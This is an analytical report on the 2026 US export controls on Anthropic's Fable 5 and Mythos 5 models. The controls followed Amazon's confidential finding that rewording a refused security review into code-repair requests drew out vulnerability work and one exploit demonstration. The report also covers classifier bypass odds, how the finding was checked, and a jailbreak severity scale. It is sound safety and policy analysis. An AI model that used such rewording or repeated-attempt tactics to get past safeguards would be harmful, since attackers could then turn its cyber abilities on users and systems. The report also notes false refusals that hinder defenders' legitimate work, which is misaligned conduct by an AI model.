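That dispute was over which organisations had access to Mythos. According to two White House officials in The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic gave the administration 111 names and officials approved them. The company later disclosed that about 50 more organisations already had access, and the officials said it took days to identify them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

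A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this, saying Anthropic had shared the firm's name with its national security partners and quickly revoked the firm's access. Other news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

One of the White House officials said the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had wanted to use export controls at that point, while others in the administration urged caution. When Amazon called, officials saw the jailbreak as the latest in a series of lapses. The person close to Anthropic said the company first heard a threat of export controls on Friday, June 12. Both accounts can be true if officials had debated the controls without telling the company.

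If the officials' account is right, Amazon's report triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, even though the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. One official told the Post that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's protections and accounted for everyone who had received Mythos, but no classifier could have met the second condition.

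An earlier dispute had also damaged relations. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. By April relations showed signs of improving, and Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes a meeting between Amodei, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the export controls. The officials who spoke to the Post blamed the access list, which supports his denial, but they would have been unlikely to admit that the dispute played a part.

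### Amazon's several roles

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It also makes its own AI models. Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat* quotes Trump telling Axios that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. He was evidently referring to Amazon.

As an investor, Amazon stood to lose money if the government shut down a flagship product, which makes its warning more credible. As a competitor, it might have gained from the same shutdown. As a cloud host, it also had reason to report a danger, since attackers might rent the model through its platform or use it against its customers. These interests don't show why Jassy spoke up. He told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's models, which suggests a general concern. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he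 expected export controls to follow.

Amazon said publicly that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". That wording is consistent with the government having approached Amazon, but the people familiar with Amazon said Jassy raised the subject himself. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. If officials asked for the test, they were checking a model they already distrusted; if they did not, a chance remark on a call about something else reached the treasury secretary within a day.

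Amazon reported the flaw to Anthropic first, as security researchers normally do. But the government heard about it no more than two days after the model's release, so Anthropic had little time to reproduce the result, rate its severity and prepare a fix before officials demanded an answer. Once the controls were in place, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations.

### How an export control reaches people inside the United States

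The Export Administration Regulations control what US companies may send abroad, including goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". A foreign person is broadly an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. Under the Commerce Department's theory, Anthropic was exporting Fable 5 to Canada if it let a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco use it.

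The department imposed the control through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once and avoids the public consultation a new rule would require. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

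Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person "wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. If Lutnick did tell Amodei that a complete shutdown was the goal, the rule about foreigners was a way to achieve it.

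Press reports disagreed about whether the letter gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, which had also seen a copy, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Most likely, the letter named a category of risk that the regulations recognise but gave no facts about Fable 5 to support it. If so, Anthropic's complaint that it received no specifics was fair.

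Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in listed countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the first provision, but the firm knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreign person.

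It is even less certain that using a hosted model counts as an export. The user types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

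Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply, that access to a model might amount to releasing its technology because someone who asks it enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

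Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare before the text of the letter was public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later.

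### The case for acting at once

On June 12 officials had a warning from Amazon, which knew Mythos well and had money at stake in Anthropic. Nolan reports that Sacks called Amazon a highly credible partner of both sides. Anthropic had said that models in Mythos's class were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added, and Amazon warned that the safeguards could be bypassed. Other companies were calling too. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and the longer it stayed available, the more time attackers had to find the same technique.

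Anthropic answered that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, but this addressed only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials also had to consider what a more determined attacker might obtain with the same method, and on Friday afternoon nobody could be sure. The government could reverse an unnecessary shutdown within weeks, unlike an attack on a power grid. Sacks wrote that it was "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could think a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable was not serious.

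This is a good argument for a short pause while experts test the technique, but a weaker one for keeping the model off for 18 days. Its strength also depends on whether anyone did the testing. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Neither is reported to have said when this work was done. If the tests came before the letter, the testers had about a day to run them after Jassy called Bessent.

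### Objections from security experts

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on Sunday, June 14, to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Gold dates the letter to Monday. The signatories wrote that other leading models had the same issue and that taking the best tools from defenders "without a good reason" was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. They asked the government to commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

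Alex Stamos, the first signatory and a former chief security officer of Facebook, had seen the research. He accepted that it contained valid findings but saw no unique capability that justified such a reaction. "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty," he told the Post. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. Still, none of the officials who called the finding dangerous has published evidence contradicting her or Stamos.

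The order puzzled several supporters of AI export controls, including Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation. He told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons employed at Anthropic from doing research. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with the government. Anthropic's cooperation before the launch had not protected it. A lab that expects a 90-minute deadline after reporting a flaw has a reason to investigate quietly first, which would leave the government with later and poorer information.

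### Objections from Congress

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, accepted that national security requires discretion but was struck by "the absence of any meaningful process". Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar concerns in a June 18 letter to Lutnick (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026) and requested a reply by June 26. They asked whether he had sent or planned similar letters to other developers, and whether any general control would go through public consultation and interagency review. They also asked what analysis had preceded the order and whether Anthropic's system could do anything that other AI tools could not, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo.

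At the July hearing, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

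Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next lab come forward if its review process was voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process. An unnamed person had told Axios much the same in June, calling the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime". On August 4 five Senate Democrats wrote to the administration about what *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security.

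## The unpublished Amazon report and the problem of checking it

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the Amazon report that led to the shutdown of Fable 5. Some news coverage gives a different impression. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* and TechSpot both call it a "threat intelligence report", a term security companies often use for research they publish. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), described it as the White House's report. Readers can learn what Amazon found only from the accounts of Anthropic, two outside experts who read the research, and unnamed officials.

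### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, whom Anthropic privately asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source software with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it helped when they then asked for repairs to the code. In several further steps, some manual, the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

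Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software, according to *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). But the test scripts were still sensitive. To show that a repair works, a tester usually triggers the flaw in the old version of the program and then shows that the same input doesn't trigger it in the new one. Code that triggers a flaw is called a proof of concept, and an attacker can build on it. Alex Stamos, the other outside expert who says he reviewed the research, thought the ability to write such code had alarmed the White House, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

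Anthropic's two statements differ on what the technique produced. On June 12 Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The government had described its evidence only orally, so Anthropic could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. On June 30, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The June 12 statement had mentioned neither this nor the planted flaws in Moussouris's account, which "previously known" does not describe well. Planted flaws are a somewhat harder test because a model may remember a catalogued vulnerability from its training data but has to find a new one by reading the code.

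Officials and their allies used more alarming language. Sources told Axios that Amazon had gained access to portions of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, any answer that gets past Fable 5's classifiers literally comes from Mythos, even if it concerns a trivial bug. The sources' description is therefore compatible with Anthropic's and gives little information about what the researchers obtained. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, an Italian article that relies on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the researchers reportedly found vulnerabilities in at least four programs.

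Amazon has revealed almost nothing about the report. It did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model, and it says it does not share details of its discussions with governments. On June 30 Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of its cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. Herzog praised the result but did not describe the report or say how serious Amazon had considered the problem. The reason for the research is also uncertain. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites Politico's source as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, at the House hearing in July, would not confirm or deny that Amazon's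 chief executive had raised concerns.

### A failed safeguard or a permitted repair

Officials had reason to call this a failed safeguard. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws, but after the researchers changed the request, it did work that depended on finding them. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process to spot vulnerabilities, since the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. If the refusal was deliberate, rewording the request defeated it. Moussouris herself said the researchers were trying to get past the safeguards. According to CyberScoop, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking much more dangerous abilities would soon follow.

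Moussouris nevertheless denies that the result was a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks a model that helps with this is doing its job. Fortune (2026) reports that she also said the research was not geared towards offensive purposes. This is consistent with her remark about the researchers' aims if they set out to break the safeguards but ended up doing ordinary defensive work. She thinks Fable 5's first answer was the mistake, because it should have agreed to the security review.

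Anthropic's classifier rules help to test both positions, though the company published them in detail only after Fable 5 had returned. Anthropic classes the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, which would cover most of the repairs that Amazon's researchers requested. It classes requests to find flaws that other models can also find as low-risk dual use, which the safety margin partly covers. The refused review probably belonged in this second class, since the researchers had used known or planted flaws. On these two points, the rules support Moussouris's position.

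The demonstration of an exploit is harder to defend. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits". It makes an exception for finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but the published rules contain none for exploiting them. Read literally, the rules required the classifiers to stop even an elementary demonstration. A defender could reply that a script for checking a patch may consist of the same few lines of code as a simple exploit. The rules do not specify how to classify such a script.

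Anthropic's position changed during the dispute. A company source told Axios in June that its officials had told the administration the finding did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30 Anthropic was calling the finding a borderline case, in which the technique had given access to one behaviour that the safeguards block out of caution. That description is fair for the repairs but fits the demonstration less well, because exploit development is supposed to lie beyond the safety margin.

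The safeguard seems to have failed at least once by Anthropic's published standard, but most of what the researchers obtained was work the company meant to permit. Whether that justified taking the model away from everyone depends on how much harm someone could do with the technique.

### What other models could do

A baseline comparison tests whether an attacker gains anything from a jailbreak. If other available models produce the same output when asked directly, the jailbreak adds little danger. Anthropic ran two such comparisons using the material in Amazon's report.

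For finding the vulnerabilities, it reported that many less capable models could identify the same ones as Fable 5. It named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the single exploit demonstration, it tested eight models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration:

| Developer | Models that reproduced the demonstration |
|---|---|
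| Anthropic | Three versions of Claude Opus (4.8, 4.7 and 4.6), plus Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 |

These results are the best evidence that the reported outputs were not dangerous in themselves. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so the demonstration evidently required no rare skill. The inclusion of Kimi K2.7 also matters because a US export control on Fable 5 does not stop attackers from using a Chinese model. Anthropic had said in its first statement that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass. If so, an attacker who wanted these particular results would not need the jailbreak.

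Kahn reports that the open letter from security experts reached a similar conclusion and named several of the same models. But the letter does not count as a replication of the comparison, because Moussouris wrote that her co-signers had not yet read Amazon's paper. They knew from their own work what other models could do, but most of them could not compare this with what Fable 5 had done for Amazon.

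If the flaws were simple enough for Haiku 4.5 to find, the comparison also could not show a much stronger model's advantage. An attacker would be more interested in flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models miss. To learn whether the technique exposes that ability, a tester would use it on Fable 5, have the model look for such flaws, and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. If Fable 5 found them, the technique would be dangerous even though Amazon's own examples were harmless.

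Anthropic has not published a test of this kind. It wrote that the reported technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This could mean that no such ability appeared in Amazon's examples, or that Anthropic tried harder problems and the technique failed on them. Stamos's comments support the second interpretation, which is more reassuring. He told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. But he gave no test results.

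The baseline comparison also does not measure how reliable the safeguard was. A safeguard is still faulty if bypassing it exposes nothing dangerous, and the same safeguard may be used to block more harmful tasks. Officials needed to know how often the technique worked, on what kinds of code, and whether small changes would make it work for other tasks. Nobody has published answers for the version of Fable 5 that was on sale in June.

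### Who checked the findings

Four parties outside Amazon are known to have examined the findings or the safeguards in some depth, and each had a different view of them.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Can others repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The report, the model, the classifiers and its own usage records | Low, since it was judging its own product | In part: it named the comparison models but not the flaws or prompts |
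| Moussouris | The report | Outside the company, but chosen by it | No, because the report is confidential |
| CAISI | The old and new safeguards | Separate from Anthropic, but part of the department that issued the order | No published method or results |
| NSA | Amazon's findings | Separate from both companies, but part of the government | No published method or results |

Anthropic had by far the best access, and only it could have established exactly which model answered, how the classifiers scored the request and why they let it through. It also had the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. The baseline comparison is more trustworthy than the rest of Anthropic's account, because the models are available to others, and Amazon and the government knew which flaws were involved. They could easily have exposed a false claim, and neither has publicly disputed the comparison.

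Moussouris has long experience judging which security findings matter. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities and serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. But she describes reading the paper and does not mention running the technique on Fable 5, so her review shows what Amazon wrote and how an expert interprets it, but not whether the technique worked as often as Amazon believed. She also already held firm views on export controls, and had helped renegotiate an international arrangement whose wording, as she describes it, had inadvertently restricted defensive security work.

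Her selection also caused a problem. Kahn recounts that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and disliked that Chris Krebs, a cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis. Her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can write a particular script, but a reviewer whom only one side chose is unlikely to settle a dispute with the other. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had chosen a reviewer together, they would have found it harder to dismiss the answer.

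The NSA may have reviewed Amazon's findings before the order went out. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the agency to audit them and that the agency concluded the safeguards could be stripped away. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Cairncross and Bessent cited the NSA's review as "proof" when Amodei argued that the bypass was specific. This makes the government's decision look less like a reaction to a phone call. Neither account establishes whether the agency ran the technique on Fable 5 or only studied what Amazon had sent. "Stripped away" suggests complete removal, which goes well beyond anything Moussouris, Stamos or Anthropic describes. Without the agency's results, outsiders cannot tell whether it found something worse or an official summarised a narrow finding in broad terms.

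CAISI's check should be the most useful, because its researchers test models professionally, do not work for Anthropic, and examined the safeguards both before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI found both versions extraordinarily strong, but the public has no account of this verdict from CAISI itself. The reported verdict covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't include a success rate for Amazon's technique on the old version. CAISI has not said whether it considered the technique a serious failure. The verdict is also puzzling because Kessler, at the hearing, pointed to CAISI for the analysis behind the restrictions. If both accounts are right, CAISI supplied the grounds for restricting a model whose original safeguards it thought extraordinarily strong. It may have thought that the safeguards were strong but the underlying model was dangerous enough for even a small gap to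 matter.

The government's formal explanation for lifting the controls does not resolve this. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. The withdrawal notice refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product ends up with someone who should not have it. The word "now" implies that the risk had changed, but the published passage gives no details of what had changed or how officials measured it.

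### What a checker needs

To confirm a confidential jailbreak report, someone outside the two companies would need at least the following:

- The exact prompts, with any files and earlier messages, since in this case a change of request separated refusal from help.
- The complete outputs. "It found vulnerabilities" could describe anything from a vague warning to working attack code.
- The versions of the model and its classifiers, the settings, and a record of which model gave each answer.
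- A description of what people did by hand between the model's answers.
- The number of attempts, including the failures, and the share that succeeded.
- The results of giving the same task to other models and tools, with the same hints and the same number of tries.

Testers can easily overlook the record of which model answered and, because of the fallback to Opus 4.8, may attribute an answer to the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a team that reported its score there as Fable 5's would have been measuring Opus 4.8.

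The classifier version matters because Anthropic has since replaced the one that Amazon tested. If the technique fails today, that doesn't show whether it worked in June. CAISI could compare the old and new safeguards only because Anthropic still had the old ones and gave it access. An independent researcher with an ordinary account cannot make that comparison.

Failed attempts to reproduce an attack are stronger evidence that it doesn't work when there are more of them. An attack that works one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so a developer who tried it 20 times might wrongly conclude that it did not work. If attempts are independent, a tester needs about 300 consecutive failures to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Moussouris's public account does not include the number of attempts Amazon made, and Anthropic has not published the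 number of attempts behind its own figures.

There are good reasons not to publish the whole package. The prompts may work on other companies' models, whose developers have had no chance to fix them. If the outputs include exploits for unpatched software, publishing them puts that software's users at risk even after the AI developer has fixed its classifier. Attackers can use classifier scores to learn which changes bring a blocked request closer to approval, and they can use even a success rate to judge whether another attempt is worthwhile.

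These reasons apply less to Amazon's report than to most. The software flaws it described were already public or existed only in code written for the test. Moussouris outlined the technique on her company's website while Fable 5 was offline, and Fortune put it in a headline. The public therefore knows roughly how the researchers got their result, which developers usually want to keep secret, but not how many times they tried or how often they succeeded, which would help an attacker much less. An independent laboratory that both sides trusted could have run the full test in private and released those figures within days.

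Publication alone would not have settled the argument, as another claim about Fable 5 from the same week shows. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had jailbroken the model, and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also said that getting a model to continue after a conversational refusal does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. Anyone could look at the screenshots, but only Anthropic had the records to show which model had produced them, so readers could not check its claim about where they came from.

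### The new classifier

Anthropic says the classifier it trained during the shutdown, working with the government, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reports 99.9%, but Anthropic does not claim that much in its own post, and the difference matters when an attacker keeps trying.

If exactly 99% of attempts fail, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. If the classifier blocked 99.9% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%, and reaching 50% would take 693 attempts.

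Attempts may not be independent, and this can help either side. A classifier usually gives similar scores to identical requests, so repeating a blocked prompt may achieve nothing. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1% of wordings always get through and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording and sends it 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, while one who picks 100 wordings at random has the full 63% chance. The second attacker's first success would also supply a prompt that works every time.

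The simple calculation leaves out two effects. Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked a request, so a capable attacker can learn from each failure rather than pick wordings at random, which would raise the success rate over time. But a long series of blocked requests also gives Anthropic more chances to detect the account through its monitoring and close it.

It is also unclear what Anthropic counted as a case. A single attack may involve many requests, and blocking one does not necessarily stop the attack. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit vulnerabilities, recorded when Anthropic's safeguards interrupted two other models. The safeguards blocked at least one turn in 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 and in 42 of 99 with Opus 5. In four of those 24 runs and seven of those 42, or one in six for each model, the agent still triggered one of the benchmark's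 probes, which register a successful exploit. These figures do not measure Fable 5's new classifier, since the models and tasks were different, but they show that the share of requests a classifier blocks can differ greatly from the share of attacks it defeats.

Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of the remaining cases, the model may provide information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, an attacker with a 63% chance of getting something past the classifier has a lower chance of getting something useful, and repeated attempts would mostly produce fragments. But Anthropic has not published examples of these answers or said who judged them, and several vague answers might be more useful together than separately. CAISI may have checked this when it tested the new safeguards, but any such results are not public.

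Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the particular technique, so she was wrong if she meant that no classifier could recognise it. But her main argument was that a fix would hurt defenders, and the evidence supports that. Anthropic acknowledged extra false alarms in routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published in July, Moussouris called this exactly the harm she had warned about. Defenders who trip the classifier get an answer from Opus 4.8, and she thinks most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5.

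Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, and Moussouris did not measure how much work defenders lose. The harm to defenders also depends on the task. Opus 4.8 can repair a simple flaw about as well as anyone needs, but a defender with a difficult flaw loses the stronger model, which would help most with that kind of work.

The fallback also limits what the repair achieves. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. An attacker looking for the flaws in Amazon's report may therefore get much the same result. The repair would protect people only if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic's baseline comparison left open whether it could.

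Anthropic later seems to have moved the boundary in the direction Moussouris wanted, at least for another model. Opus 5, released on July 24, lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code, and its classifiers intervene far less often than Fable 5's, according to the security company MindFort. The many blocked runs in *MobileCybench* suggest that Opus 5 remains restricted when an agent tries to exploit what it finds. A proof of concept written to test a repair still falls between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it.

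## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

When Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued over Amazon's finding in June 2026, they had no common scale for its severity. On June 30, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was working on one with other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing (Quartz, 2026). A few days later Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it hoped would let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak in consistent terms.

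The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings, CJS-1 to CJS-3 are low, medium and high severity, and CJS-4 is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

Developers probably cannot prevent every jailbreak. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article for security professionals. Developers and officials therefore need a way to grade jailbreaks and pick out those that call for an urgent response.

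### The four axes

An assessor first scores the capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and comparable AI models already on the market. The highest score, 4, means the model produces expert-level cybersecurity work, or greatly speeds up experts' own work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that helps only novices scores lower. So does output that mixes a few working attacks with many useless ones, because the attacker needs an expert's judgement to tell them apart. A jailbreak can also earn points by saving an attacker time or resources (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

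Breadth of capability gain is the number of targets, tasks or attack types on which a technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic considers broad techniques more dangerous because an attacker can repeat them at scale. Many attacks require several steps, and a broad technique is also more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort it takes to turn a technique into a working attack, assuming the attacker already knows the technique. Under Anthropic's June 30 outline, a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries would score low, and one that works on the first or second try would score high. This axis concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak that only a prompting specialist can operate may still give a veteran hacker something new.

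Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or easy enough to find that it is effectively public. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The June 30 outline, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, mentioned specialist knowledge but not confidentiality.

### From four scores to a level

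The assessor adds up the scores, and the total sets a provisional level. Under Anthropic's rules, if the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however public, easy or broad the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is dangerous on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that nobody can fix soon. The assessor may also raise the level if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed flaws to do much more harm.

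The stopping rule makes up for a limitation of adding scores. On a logarithmic scale, adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, since log *a* + log *b* = log *ab*. If risk is roughly the product of what an attacker gains from a jailbreak and how easily attackers can get and use it, the risk should be zero when the gain is zero. But a sum of scores can be high even when one of them is zero, so without the stopping rule, a well-known prompt that reliably produced information already in textbooks could reach a high level.

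Another problem with adding the scores is that a modest gain from a public, easy and broad technique can produce a higher total than an expert-level gain from a difficult technique known to one team. Assessors can raise the level of the expert-level jailbreak if they think the total underrates it, but the rules don't let anyone lower the level of the modest one.

Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, an old technique for inserting database commands into a website's input, is CJS-0 because common tutorials teach it.

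### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses three hypothetical cases to show how the baseline changes. All three are based on Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In each case, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two of the cases take place in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it. The capability gain is high because the attacker gains something that nobody else has. The third case involves a present-day model. The flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0.

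Log4Shell also shows why an assessor needs to be able to raise a level. A jailbreak that could find only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, and also 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter kept the jailbreak secret. The total might be modest even though the attacker had a way into servers around the world. An assessor could then raise the level because that one output was so dangerous.

The rule against lowering a level presumably applies within a single assessment. A later assessment would start from the tools available at that time and could come out lower. Anthropic does not specify when a finding should be reassessed or who may request it. The omission matters if a government has restricted a model because of a high score and other tools then catch up.

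### Two scores for the Amazon finding

According to Anthropic's baseline comparison, other public models could produce the same results as Fable 5 had for Amazon's researchers. On that evidence, the capability gain is 0 and the assessor stops. Officials feared something worse, namely that attackers could use such a technique to reach abilities that other models lacked. If they were right, the capability gain could be as high as 4, and the assessor would have to score the other axes too. An assessor who followed Anthropic's descriptions might arrive at these results:

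| Axis | If other models already offer the same | If the technique gives real capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, and scoring stops | 1 to 4, depending on how much it helps experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since it worked on several flaws, though all in similar work on code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling, since the request was simple but some later steps were manual |
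| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 while the report was confidential, and the full score once the technique was public |
| Level | CJS-0 | At least CJS-1, and higher if the gain is large |

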